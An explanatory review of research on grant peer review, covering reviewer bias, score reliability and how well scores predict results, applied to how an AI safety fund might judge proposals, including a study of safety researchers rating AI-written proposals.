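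A bias that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it would let too many projects pass a yes-or-no test of whether they are safety research. A bias that favours some proposals over others also distorts the ranking. Reviewers who agree strongly may share a bias, so researchers test for it by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a proposal, and checking whether the scores change. The experiments and records described here come from medical research, so any conclusions about a safety panel are inferences.

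### Closeness and novelty

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran the reviewing for a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for ideas about hormone-related disease and drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers, about a third of whom had published on such diseases, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

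The team measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. Reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own field. After adjusting for the proposal and each reviewer's general strictness, the team found that the closest pairings scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, about half the standard deviation of the remaining variation in scores (1.7 points).

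Boudreau and colleagues think it unlikely that reviewers marked down proposals close to their own expertise to hold back rivals. The penalty grew steadily with closeness instead of jumping for the very closest work, and it was no greater when a close proposal was also novel. Nearly all reviewers, junior and senior, showed the same pattern. The researchers think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults, while a proposal's merits are easier for everyone to see.

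Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary reviewing, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. On a five-point scale, the most expert reviewers scored applications 0.84 points more harshly than the least expert. These reviewers were not randomly assigned, but the agreement between the two studies makes the finding more credible.

This harshness would distort a safety fund's ranking if some proposals got more specialist readers than others. For example, a fund might send interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers but send proposals in a newer area to generalists because it has no specialists in that area. The interpretability proposals would then look worse than they are, and adding more specialist readers to each one would not fix this. Giving every proposal a similar mix of readers would reduce the problem. The effect on a safety label is harder to predict.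 Specialists who notice more faults may also notice more ways a project could advance capabilities, and so reject more true safety proposals as well as more of the others.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty, as the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. Scores rose with a little novelty and fell mainly for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which misses this pattern, puts the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel. The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping the rest of it the same. The team adjusted for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as length, but concedes that highly novel proposals may really be worse bets on average.

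If the penalty is a bias, a safety panel would underrate research agendas unlike anything already published. It might also mistake an unfamiliar approach for one unrelated to safety. A larger panel wouldn't help, since the approach would be unfamiliar to all its members.

### Seeing a colleague's low score

Many funders let reviewers see each other's opinions before they give a final score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how this changes scores in two medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone. Most then saw a made-up range of scores, such as 1–3 or 7–9, attributed to other experts. The reviewers could then revise their own score.

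Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.73 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. However, reviewers who started near the top of the scale mostly saw lower scores, and those who started near the bottom mostly saw higher ones. A fairer comparison includes only reviewers who started with middle scores, since they could be shown either. Relative to reviewers who saw scores like their own, they lowered their scores by 0.66 points or raised them by 0.50. When the team compared each reviewer's responses to different proposals, the gap widened to 0.91 down and 0.51 up. Reviewers clearly respond to colleagues' scores, and they probably respond more to lower scores than to higher ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

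In the second competition, the team asked reviewers to explain their decisions. After seeing lower scores, reviewers wrote mostly about the proposal, especially its weaknesses. After seeing similar or higher scores, they more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others.

The team also looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. A quarter of these reviewers lowered their score and 9 per cent raised it, though this imbalance may partly be because reviewers in the second competition saw lower scores about twice as often as higher ones. The spread of scores for the same proposal shrank from 2.18 to 1.92 points in one competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the other. With the revised scores, 4 of the 10 winners in one competition and 2 of the 5 in the other lost their places, although these rankings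 rest on only about two reviews per proposal.

On a safety panel, a reviewer who says a project could help companies train stronger models would probably sway colleagues more than one who says it wouldn't. Colleagues would reread the proposal looking for that danger, and they could find some sign of it in nearly any machine-learning project. The panel would then reject more capabilities projects, but also more real safety research. A funder might accept this if it thinks paying for capabilities research is much worse than missing a good safety project. It should still collect independent scores before the discussion, so that it can see how far one objection moved the other reviewers.

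### Names and reputations

The simplest way to test whether reviewers care who wrote a proposal is to change only the name on it. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) did this with NIH proposals in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*. According to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, they replaced the real names on 48 funded proposals with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman, and sent the proposals to several hundred scientists. The names made little or no difference to the scores.

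*Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the team didn't systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the study's purpose. A more basic limitation for a safety fund is that the experiment can't show whether reviewers defer to famous people or institutions, because invented scientists such as Greg Murphy and Latonya Jackson have no reputation.

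Hiding the real applicant's identity comes closer to testing this. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, used 1,200 NIH applications: 400 from Black investigators, 400 matched ones from White investigators and 400 more chosen at random from White investigators. Reviewers scored the applications both in standard form and with names, institutions and other identifying details removed. In standard form, the White investigators' applications scored 0.20 standard deviations better than the matched ones from Black investigators. Removing the details halved the gap to 0.10, but only because the White investigators' scores got worse, as the Black investigators' scores didn't improve.

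One explanation is a halo effect, in which reviewers read a proposal more generously because they know and respect the applicant or the institution. Another is that applicants write for readers who will know who they are, so their proposals fare worse when their identities are hidden. Gallo and colleagues also found signs of deference to status. Senior applicants got slightly better scores than junior ones, and their scores depended less on the reviewer's expertise.

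If halo effects are real, a safety panel would be more likely to believe that a project serves safety when the claim comes from a well-known laboratory than when it comes from an unknown applicant. In the NIH experiment, identity seems to add 0.10 standard deviations to an applicant's score, which is small compared with the noise in reviewers' scores but consistently favors the same group. The effect of a laboratory's fame could be larger, since race is at most an indirect sign of reputation.

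Anonymous review would be only a partial remedy. Nakamura and colleagues found that reviewers could still sometimes guess who the applicants were, and specialists can often recognise a group by its preliminary data or by how often it cites itself. A proposal that depends on access to a company's unreleased model would identify the applicant. Anonymity also removes useful information. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* points out that reviewers may struggle to judge whether a project is feasible without knowing who would carry it out.

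### Separating knowledge from favouritism

Reviewers who favour work related to their own may do so because they like it or because they can tell that it's good. The economist Danielle Li used NIH records to separate these explanations. The 2013 draft of her paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* covers 93,558 grant applications that NIH committees reviewed between 1992 and 2005. It counts a committee member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

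The method needs a measure of quality that also works for rejected applications. Li had one because NIH's main grants require so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if they don't get the money. She looked for papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted their citations. Papers published so soon are unlikely to have benefited from the grant.

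If *D* is the chance of funding, *Q* is quality and *R* is 1 for an applicant with a related reviewer and 0 otherwise, the core of the analysis is

*D* = *a* + *bQ* + *cR* + *d*(*R* × *Q*).

Favouritism helps related applicants whether their work is good or bad, so it appears in *c*. Better information helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones, so it appears in *d*, which measures how much more closely funding follows quality when a reviewer is related. These invented chances of funding show the difference:

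| | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No related reviewer | 10% | 30% |
| Related reviewer, favouritism only | 15% | 35% |
| Related reviewer, better information only | 5% | 35% |
| Related reviewer, both | 10% | 40% |

Scientists whom reviewers cite tend to be better scientists, and citations measure quality imperfectly, so what looked like favouritism could be quality that Li had failed to measure. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, but they are similarly qualified as scientists. Being cited by a permanent member therefore gives an applicant a more influential reader without implying that the application is better.

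Li found both effects. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. The correlation between quality and funding was also higher for related applicants. The draft puts this increase at over 50 per cent, while Gallo and colleagues report that a later version put it at 30 per cent. The published article, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

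Li's finding seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers are harsher on work close to their own. Their reviewers didn't know the applicants' identities and never met one another, while the NIH committees Li studied knew the applicants and discussed the proposals. Knowing the applicants' identities can't fully explain the difference, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers knew them too and were still harsher. But those reviewers worked alone, and each study measured closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues measured shared subject matter, Gallo and colleagues asked reviewers how well they knew the topic, and Li measured whether reviewers had used the applicant's own work. Reviewers may be strict about their subject in general but generous to people whose research they have built on.

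Reviewers on a safety panel would probably be more lenient towards applicants who share their research agenda. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models both more obedient and more capable. Reviewers who had worked on it could sincerely classify a similar proposal as safety research, while others would see a way to improve a product. These leanings would partly cancel out if the panel's members came from many agendas, but would become a shared bias if the funder recruited mainly from one.

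### Keeping experts who have a stake

Reviewers who have an interest in the result are often the people who know most, so excluding them to reduce bias also removes expertise. Li estimates that removing the influence of closely related reviewers would have lowered the quality of the research that NIH funded by about 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

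Li's draft also contains a simple model of why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. Suppose a project deserves funding if its quality is above 7, and a related reviewer gets a private benefit worth 1 point if it is funded. The reviewer will recommend any project that seems better than 6. This advice is misleading for projects between 6 and 7, but it is honest about the rest and better informed than a neutral reader's. The misleading range widens as the private benefit grows, until the committee does better to ignore the reviewer.

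Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found a similar mix of knowledge and bias in 16,636 reviews for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science. Scores predicted a project's later publications and citations only when the reviewer's own publications resembled the proposal. These specialists were generally accurate when they gave low scores but made large errors when they gave high ones. They may have been promoting their own field or simply overestimating its importance; the study didn't test which. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores didn't predict results any better.

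These findings are about identifying research that other scientists will cite, which isn't the same as research that makes AI safer. Researchers may cite a paper because it helps them build stronger models. The case for keeping experts with a stake in the field therefore depends on what a safety fund wants from them. Sorting proposals by topic doesn't require much inside knowledge if the topics are clearly defined, so the fund could leave that to neutral readers and lose little. But the people best placed to forecast whether a method will advance capabilities may work at companies that would profit from it, and their stake could be much larger than that of an academic who wants a favourite subject to do well.

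The fund could ask such people for written advice but not let them vote. It could also give their warnings more weight than their reassurances. A specialist who warns that work in their own area would mostly advance capabilities is arguing against their own interest, so the warning deserves weight unless the applicant is a direct rival. When a specialist says such work is safe, the fund needs a second opinion from someone who understands the method but has no stake in it. If the fund applied this rule too strictly, it would reinforce the influence of negative opinions that Lane and colleagues found, and it would turn away good projects because nobody neutral knew enough to defend them.

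## Whether experts can predict what research will produce

Reviewers can agree closely, show little bias, and still choose projects that produce nothing useful. NIH records allow a comparison between its committees' scores and what the funded projects later produced, but two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same records.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the first analysis in *Science* in 2015. They examined 137,215 grants of NIH's main type, awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review committee had given each grant a percentile score, with lower numbers being better. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. Grants with better scores tended to produce more papers, citations and patents.

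That alone doesn't show that reviewers learn anything from a proposal. An applicant with many well-known papers will probably do well again, so a committee could predict success just by reading CVs. Li and Agha therefore made a series of comparisons, each holding more factors constant. The table shows how much less a grant produced if its score was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

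| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Most of the link with citations remains, so reviewers seem to add information. Their scores were best at predicting rare successes. A score one standard deviation worse meant 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their year. The scores did not help in avoiding papers that hardly anyone cited.

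Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a randomly chosen grant from the less-cited half 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the best 20 per cent of applications and NIH could choose among them by lottery.

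### Why the two analyses disagree

The two results differ less than they seem to. Grants in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 18.6 per cent is about 54 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation, so their scores also explain only about 1 per cent of the variation. Li and Agha emphasise how the average changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues emphasise how poorly the score predicts individual successes. An agency that awards thousands of grants can benefit from a small difference in averages, but a small fund choosing between two proposals with similar scores gains almost nothing from it.

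The choice of sample matters less than one might expect. Each percentile point corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, compared with 5 or 6 in the full sample. This is partly because scores predict best at the top, where grants scoring 2 or better clearly outperformed the rest. It is also because about 1 per cent of Li and Agha's grants scored worse than 50. NIH staff had made exceptions for these grants, which did unusually well and so weaken the overall trend.

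*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a later review, concludes that there is essentially no signal between scores of 2 and 20. The evidence for this is weak, because Fang and colleagues checked whether grants with a given score did significantly better than grants at every worse score. Grants scoring 3 would fail this test if their citations were too close to those of grants scoring 4, even if citations fell steadily all the way to 20.

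Another explanation for the signal at the top, according to the same review, is that established scientists attract both good scores and citations because they are established. Li and Agha adjusted for career and publication record, which counts against this explanation, but those adjustments can't capture every form of prestige.

Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award. They suspected that this made the scores seem to predict citations better than they do, because newer grants tend to have better scores and papers now receive more citations. But when Li and Agha compared only grants from the same committee and year, the link between scores and citations became slightly stronger.

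### What rejected proposals would have produced

Neither team could see what the rejected applications would have achieved. In 2007 and 2008 NIH funded 17.4 per cent of new applications, and 97 per cent of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that studies of funded grants therefore can't be valid tests of review. The statistical problem is real, although both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of its reviews and so had an interest in the answer.

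A selection test for trainee pilots illustrates the problem. Among all applicants, test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13 per cent with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was just as good in the smaller group, but the narrower range of scores lowered the correlation, just as it lowers an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

There is a standard correction for this. If *r* is the correlation among selected cases, and scores vary *u* times as widely among all cases, the correlation for all cases is

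*ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

In the sample of Fang and colleagues, *r* is about 0.09 and the standard deviation of the scores is 5.6. Percentiles for all applications would have a standard deviation of about 29, so *u* is 5.2 and the corrected correlation is about 0.4. This is probably too high. The formula assumes that citations fall by 9.6 with each further point all the way down the ranking, and at that rate the average grant would have no citations by about the 40th percentile.

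Lindner and Nakamura also point out that NIH chose about 15 per cent of its grants out of score order. Its staff pick the most promising applications from those with worse scores and negotiate changes to fix their weaknesses, which would make the original scores look less accurate than they were. But NIH also cut these projects' budgets and durations more than other projects', which could have the opposite effect.

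A more direct test came in 2009, when a US economic stimulus law unexpectedly gave NIH money to fund projects that it would otherwise have turned down. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that the regularly funded projects produced more publications, with greater impact, than the extra ones. NIH's ranking therefore seems to be somewhat informative even near the cut-off. The same law also paid for extra awards to small businesses, where the difference was small or absent, according to a summary by Gowder for the research-policy organisation SSTI. But that comparison included only 19 extra awards and 479 regular ones, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

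Franzoni and colleagues tried to correct statistically for the missing outcomes in their study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They estimated each proposal's chance of winning funding, then used this estimate to adjust the link between scores and results among the funded proposals. The method requires a variable that affects funding without affecting the research itself. They chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications in a month, on the theory that busy reviewers make noisier decisions. The correction would fail if busy months also brought different kinds of proposal.

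With the correction, scores from all reviewers together were at best weak predictors. When a specialist's score was one quintile worse, the project later had 20 per cent fewer publications and 63 per cent fewer citations. The foundation hadn't assigned proposals at random, so specialists may have predicted better than other reviewers only because they received proposals that were easier to judge.

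Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a trial that removes this problem by randomly assigning biomedical researchers a proposal either close to their own work or further from it. The researchers forecast specific results, including publications, citations and press mentions. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026).

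*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) calls the evidence on panel scores mixed. It cites Guthrie and colleagues' 2018 review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best.

### Whether disagreement is a sign of promise

The spread of reviewers' scores might be useful even if the average predicts little. A proposal that divides reviewers could be risky but have a chance of a large success, and some researchers have suggested that funders should favour such proposals.

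Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) tested this in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, using 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications had a median of 10 reviewers. They adjusted citations for field and year, then compared them with the average reviewer score and with the standard deviation and range of scores, which measured disagreement.

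Projects with the best average scores received about twice the usual number of citations. Disagreement among reviewers predicted neither the number of citations nor how widely they varied. A third of the projects received no citations, and this was no more common where reviewers had disagreed.

The study included only funded projects, which limits what a funder can learn from it. When reviewers disagreed strongly about one of these projects, it was usually because one or more of them had given it a much worse score than the others. A proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would have had too low an average to win funding, so it wouldn't be in the data. The study therefore provides some evidence about projects that won funding despite a very low score, but almost none about proposals that only one reviewer favored, which are the ones that supporters of the idea most want to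 fund.

### Forecasting whether a finding will replicate

Citations depend on fashion and luck as well as on the research. Replication gives forecasters a clearer target. They read a published finding and estimate the chance that repeating the experiment will confirm it, and then another team repeats it.

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested whether researchers could predict which psychology findings would replicate. Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same with economics experiments in 2016 and with social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. In each study, researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the final price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability of replication.

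| Findings | Number | Share that replicated | Average market forecast | Markets on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 41 | 39% | 55% | 71% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% |
| Social science, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% |

Someone who always bet on the more common outcome would have been right 61 or 62 per cent of the time in all three projects. The economics market did no better than that, the psychology market did slightly better, and the 2018 market did much better. Traders in the economics and psychology markets overestimated the share of findings that would replicate by about 15 percentage points, while those in the 2018 market were almost exactly right. Trading may have helped in psychology, because the average answers to a survey taken before the market opened were right only 58 per cent of the time.

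The Australian repliCATS project used structured discussion instead of a market. In small groups, participants made private estimates, discussed the finding, and then estimated again. In a validation test, the groups classified 84 per cent of 25 findings correctly.

Cancer researchers did much worse. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman reported researchers' forecasts for the first six replications in a large cancer-biology project. On average, the researchers gave a 75 per cent chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50 per cent chance that the effect would be as large as before. Of the five replications with results, none succeeded on either measure. Five studies are too few to judge calibration in general, but a forecast of 50 per cent for every question about significance would have been closer than the average researcher's.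 Forecasters with stronger citation records were more accurate, while those with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. This fits Franzoni and colleagues' finding that specialists make large errors when they are enthusiastic.

Replication forecasters have a large advantage over a grant panel because they can see the original result, the sample size and the strength of the statistical evidence, whereas the panel has only a research plan.

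### Picking the AI idea that will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two AI research ideas had done better on most of a set of benchmarks (standard tests of performance). Each question described two ideas from the same conference paper, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and left out the results.

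Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs of ideas in their own area, and most had published in that area. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, which is no better than chance. After seeing the answers, the team picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and this group still scored only 60 per cent.

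The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Their individual votes matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each vote helps to form the majority it is compared with, so if five people voted by tossing coins, 69 per cent of their votes would still match the majority on average.

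The same study trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. The model was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs, or 64.4 per cent. That was seven more than the experts got right, a lead that could be luck. Its score of 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much more reliable, though no people attempted that set. It also scored 63.6 per cent on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, whose results it couldn't have seen in training. Without the study's training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with similar training could match or beat the leading general ones.

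The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as challenging. A panel that spent an hour on each might do better. But their task was simpler than a panel's in one respect, because both ideas in a pair had the same goal and the experts only had to say which would achieve it.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ratings of an idea predict ratings of the finished work. They took 43 ideas that reviewers had already scored, all for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had come up with 19 of them, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. The team randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A new panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had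 come from.

The scores before and after hardly correlated:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The overall correlation of 0.16 is based on only 19 human ideas, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noise in the scores would also lower the correlation, even if the reviewers had some real foresight. If the average scores at each stage had a reliability of 0.5, a panel that perfectly predicted the quality of the finished work would still show a correlation of only 0.5. Still, the results are no evidence that the first reviewers could tell which ideas would succeed.

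Reviewers predicted that the human ideas would average 4.8 out of 10 for effectiveness, and the finished projects did, but the reviewers couldn't predict which ideas would do better than others. For the AI ideas, even the average was wrong, falling from a predicted 6.0 to 4.1. Many of the first reviewers had assumed that the method would work and considered how exciting that would be. They also overlooked high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods, which became obvious once someone had done the experiments. A funder could similarly overrate proposals written with AI if their strengths are easy to see on paper but their weaknesses appear only in practice.

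### What citations and benchmarks leave out

Even a panel that could predict all these results might be poor at choosing safety research. Six of the projects Si and colleagues commissioned were about safety, including one on making a model behave as if it had forgotten certain knowledge. Reviewers scored these, like the other projects, for novelty, excitement, soundness and effectiveness, but nobody scored whether they would help make models more capable.

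Citations are a doubtful measure even of scientific quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and that studies with striking results attract more citations than equally relevant studies with weak or negative results. A safety fund has a further problem, because researchers who use a paper to build stronger models also cite it. Patents are even less suitable. NIH has good reason to want its research to lead to products, but commercial use of a safety project may be a sign that it advanced capabilities.

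A simple model shows how misleading citations could be. Suppose a project's citations are the sum of its use in safety research, *S*, and its use in capabilities research, *C*, and take *S* − *C* as its differential safety value. The covariance between the two quantities is

Cov(*S* + *C*, *S* − *C*) = Var(*S*) − Var(*C*).

If projects differ more in their use for capabilities than in their use for safety, this correlation is negative, and the most-cited projects tend to have the lowest differential value. For example, if *C* has twice the standard deviation of *S* and the two are unrelated, the correlation is −0.6. A panel that predicted citations perfectly and funded the projects with the most would then do worse than a lottery. If the fund had already screened out the projects that were most useful for capabilities, *C* would vary less and the correlation could become positive. Real citations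 don't measure effects this neatly, but a fund can't assume that more-cited projects have higher differential value.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. Of the five topics that Wen and colleagues gave their experts, only alignment was about safety. The others were reasoning, AI agents, long texts and efficiency, where a better score usually means a more capable system. Even safety benchmarks need interpretation, because a high attack success rate is a good result for a paper that proposes an attack and a bad one for a paper that proposes a defence. The people who checked the dataset had to correct labels that had this backwards. A defence can also score better because the underlying model has become better at following instructions in general.

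A fund that wants to test how well its panel predicts results would have to ask reviewers to forecast each project's effects on safety and capabilities separately, then record both outcomes. The effect on capabilities would be harder to measure, because a technique may spread through products for years, and researchers still dispute the overall effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

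## Experiments in which AI safety researchers judge proposals

The reviewers in most of these studies came from medicine, social science or machine learning in general. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came much closer to the work of a safety fund by asking ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for safety projects. They wanted to build a benchmark for AI models, but first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with each other.

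Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all the proposals that were judged. The team started with 93 human-written proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports four-month safety projects. Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have inspired each one. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and AI graders and a human-supervised AI agent narrowed each set to three, favouring those most similar to the human-written proposals. The final versions were about 250 words long.

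The ten raters had six months to four years of experience in safety research. Four of them read each set of three proposals, as if they were mentors choosing projects for the fellowship. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence in judging that set as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, whose members discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, a procedure similar to some structured methods for eliciting expert judgement. The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so each pair's scores could be used to check the other's.

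### Agreement before and after discussion

Baig and colleagues took each rater's preference between two proposals for the same question and checked whether the members of the other pair shared it. People choosing at random would agree half the time. The table gives the rate of agreement, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
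| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, then, the raters agreed hardly more often than coin tosses would. To compare this with other studies, suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. A rate of agreement *P* then corresponds to a correlation between two raters' scores of

*ρ* = sin(π(*P* − ½)).

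A figure of 53 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.09, well below the 0.2 to 0.4 that most studies of grant review find for single reviews. The margin of error includes correlations up to about 0.25, but 0.09 is the best estimate. At that correlation, the average of four raters would have a reliability of only 0.28 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

The proposals may partly explain the low agreement. One model wrote all of them, and the filtering had already removed those that the AI graders rated weak. About 72 per cent of scores were 2 or 3. Agreement is usually lower when proposals are this similar, as it was when Pier and colleagues gave NIH reviewers only funded applications. Some raters also judged proposals in areas of safety research outside their expertise.

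Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement fell from 53 to 49 per cent, which could easily be chance. Carnes and Pier saw something similar at NIH, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

The one encouraging figure is the 68 per cent agreement for strongly confident judgements after discussion. Baig and colleagues describe this as a rise of 15 percentage points from 53 per cent, but discussion accounts for at most 9 of those points, because strongly confident raters already agreed 59 per cent of the time beforehand. With so few comparisons, a difference of 9 points could be luck. The team also tried averaging each confident rater's first scores with their partner's instead of using discussion. Agreement was then 57 per cent, which suggests that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't, though this figure comes from only 44 pairs of proposals.

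If the effect is real, discussion may have helped raters recognise which of their judgements were sound, without improving their judgements overall. Agreement rose for strongly confident judgements and fell for the rest. A fund could still find this useful, acting on the confident judgements and getting more opinions on the others. But only 65 of the 353 comparisons (18 per cent) were confident, so the fund would need more opinions on most of its proposals. One rater also supplied about half of the confident judgements, and those agreed with the other pair's judgements 62 per cent of the time.

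### How 53 per cent became 77

The benchmark required pairs in which one proposal could fairly be called better, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a single rater, after discussion, had strong confidence about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Two points is more than twice the standard deviation of the scores.

The two-point rule raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68 to 83 per cent, but left only 18 pairs to measure agreement on. To get more pairs, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. Often no rater had scored both proposals in these pairs, so the team randomly picked one score for each proposal from the raters who hadn't discussed it with the original rater. This imitates a funder who gives each proposal to a different reader and picks the one with the higher score. On these pairs, the two-point rule raised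 agreement from 64 to 79 per cent.

The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. The other raters' scores were tied on seven pairs. On the remaining 85, their preferences matched the benchmark's 77 per cent of the time, which is the published estimate of human performance.

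The estimate depends a good deal on how the team filtered the pairs. When they removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, it ranged from 70 to 82 per cent. It was about 70 per cent without the four most common proposals. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional estimate of 83 per cent, from pairs where another rater had scored both proposals, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. They had also collected judgements from four of the raters on 24 more questions, about proposals generated by a different method. They left these out because they thought the much lower agreement meant worse data. That may be right, but leaving out judgements because raters disagreed about them will raise any estimate of agreement.

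A funder can't expect a panel to be 77 per cent accurate on ordinary proposals, mainly because the filters removed nearly all the hard choices. If the ten raters shared the work equally, each scored 54 proposals, which form 1,431 pairs. That makes over 14,000 possible comparisons across the ten raters, of which the benchmark contains 92. Across all levels of confidence, and with a gap of only one point, raters agreed on about 51 per cent of the pairs from different questions. That is much nearer to what a fund would see if it gave each proposal to one reader and had to decide on all of them.

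The figure also measures agreement with individual raters, because each "correct" answer in the benchmark is one rater's preference. Three of the ten raters supplied 79 of the 92 answers. Nobody carried out the projects, so there is no way to know whether the preferred proposals would have produced better research. If most safety researchers share a bias, the benchmark would not reveal it.

The 77 per cent figure is for individual readers. A panel that averaged several readers' scores would probably match the benchmark more often, though the pairs would still be easy ones.

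### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
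| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
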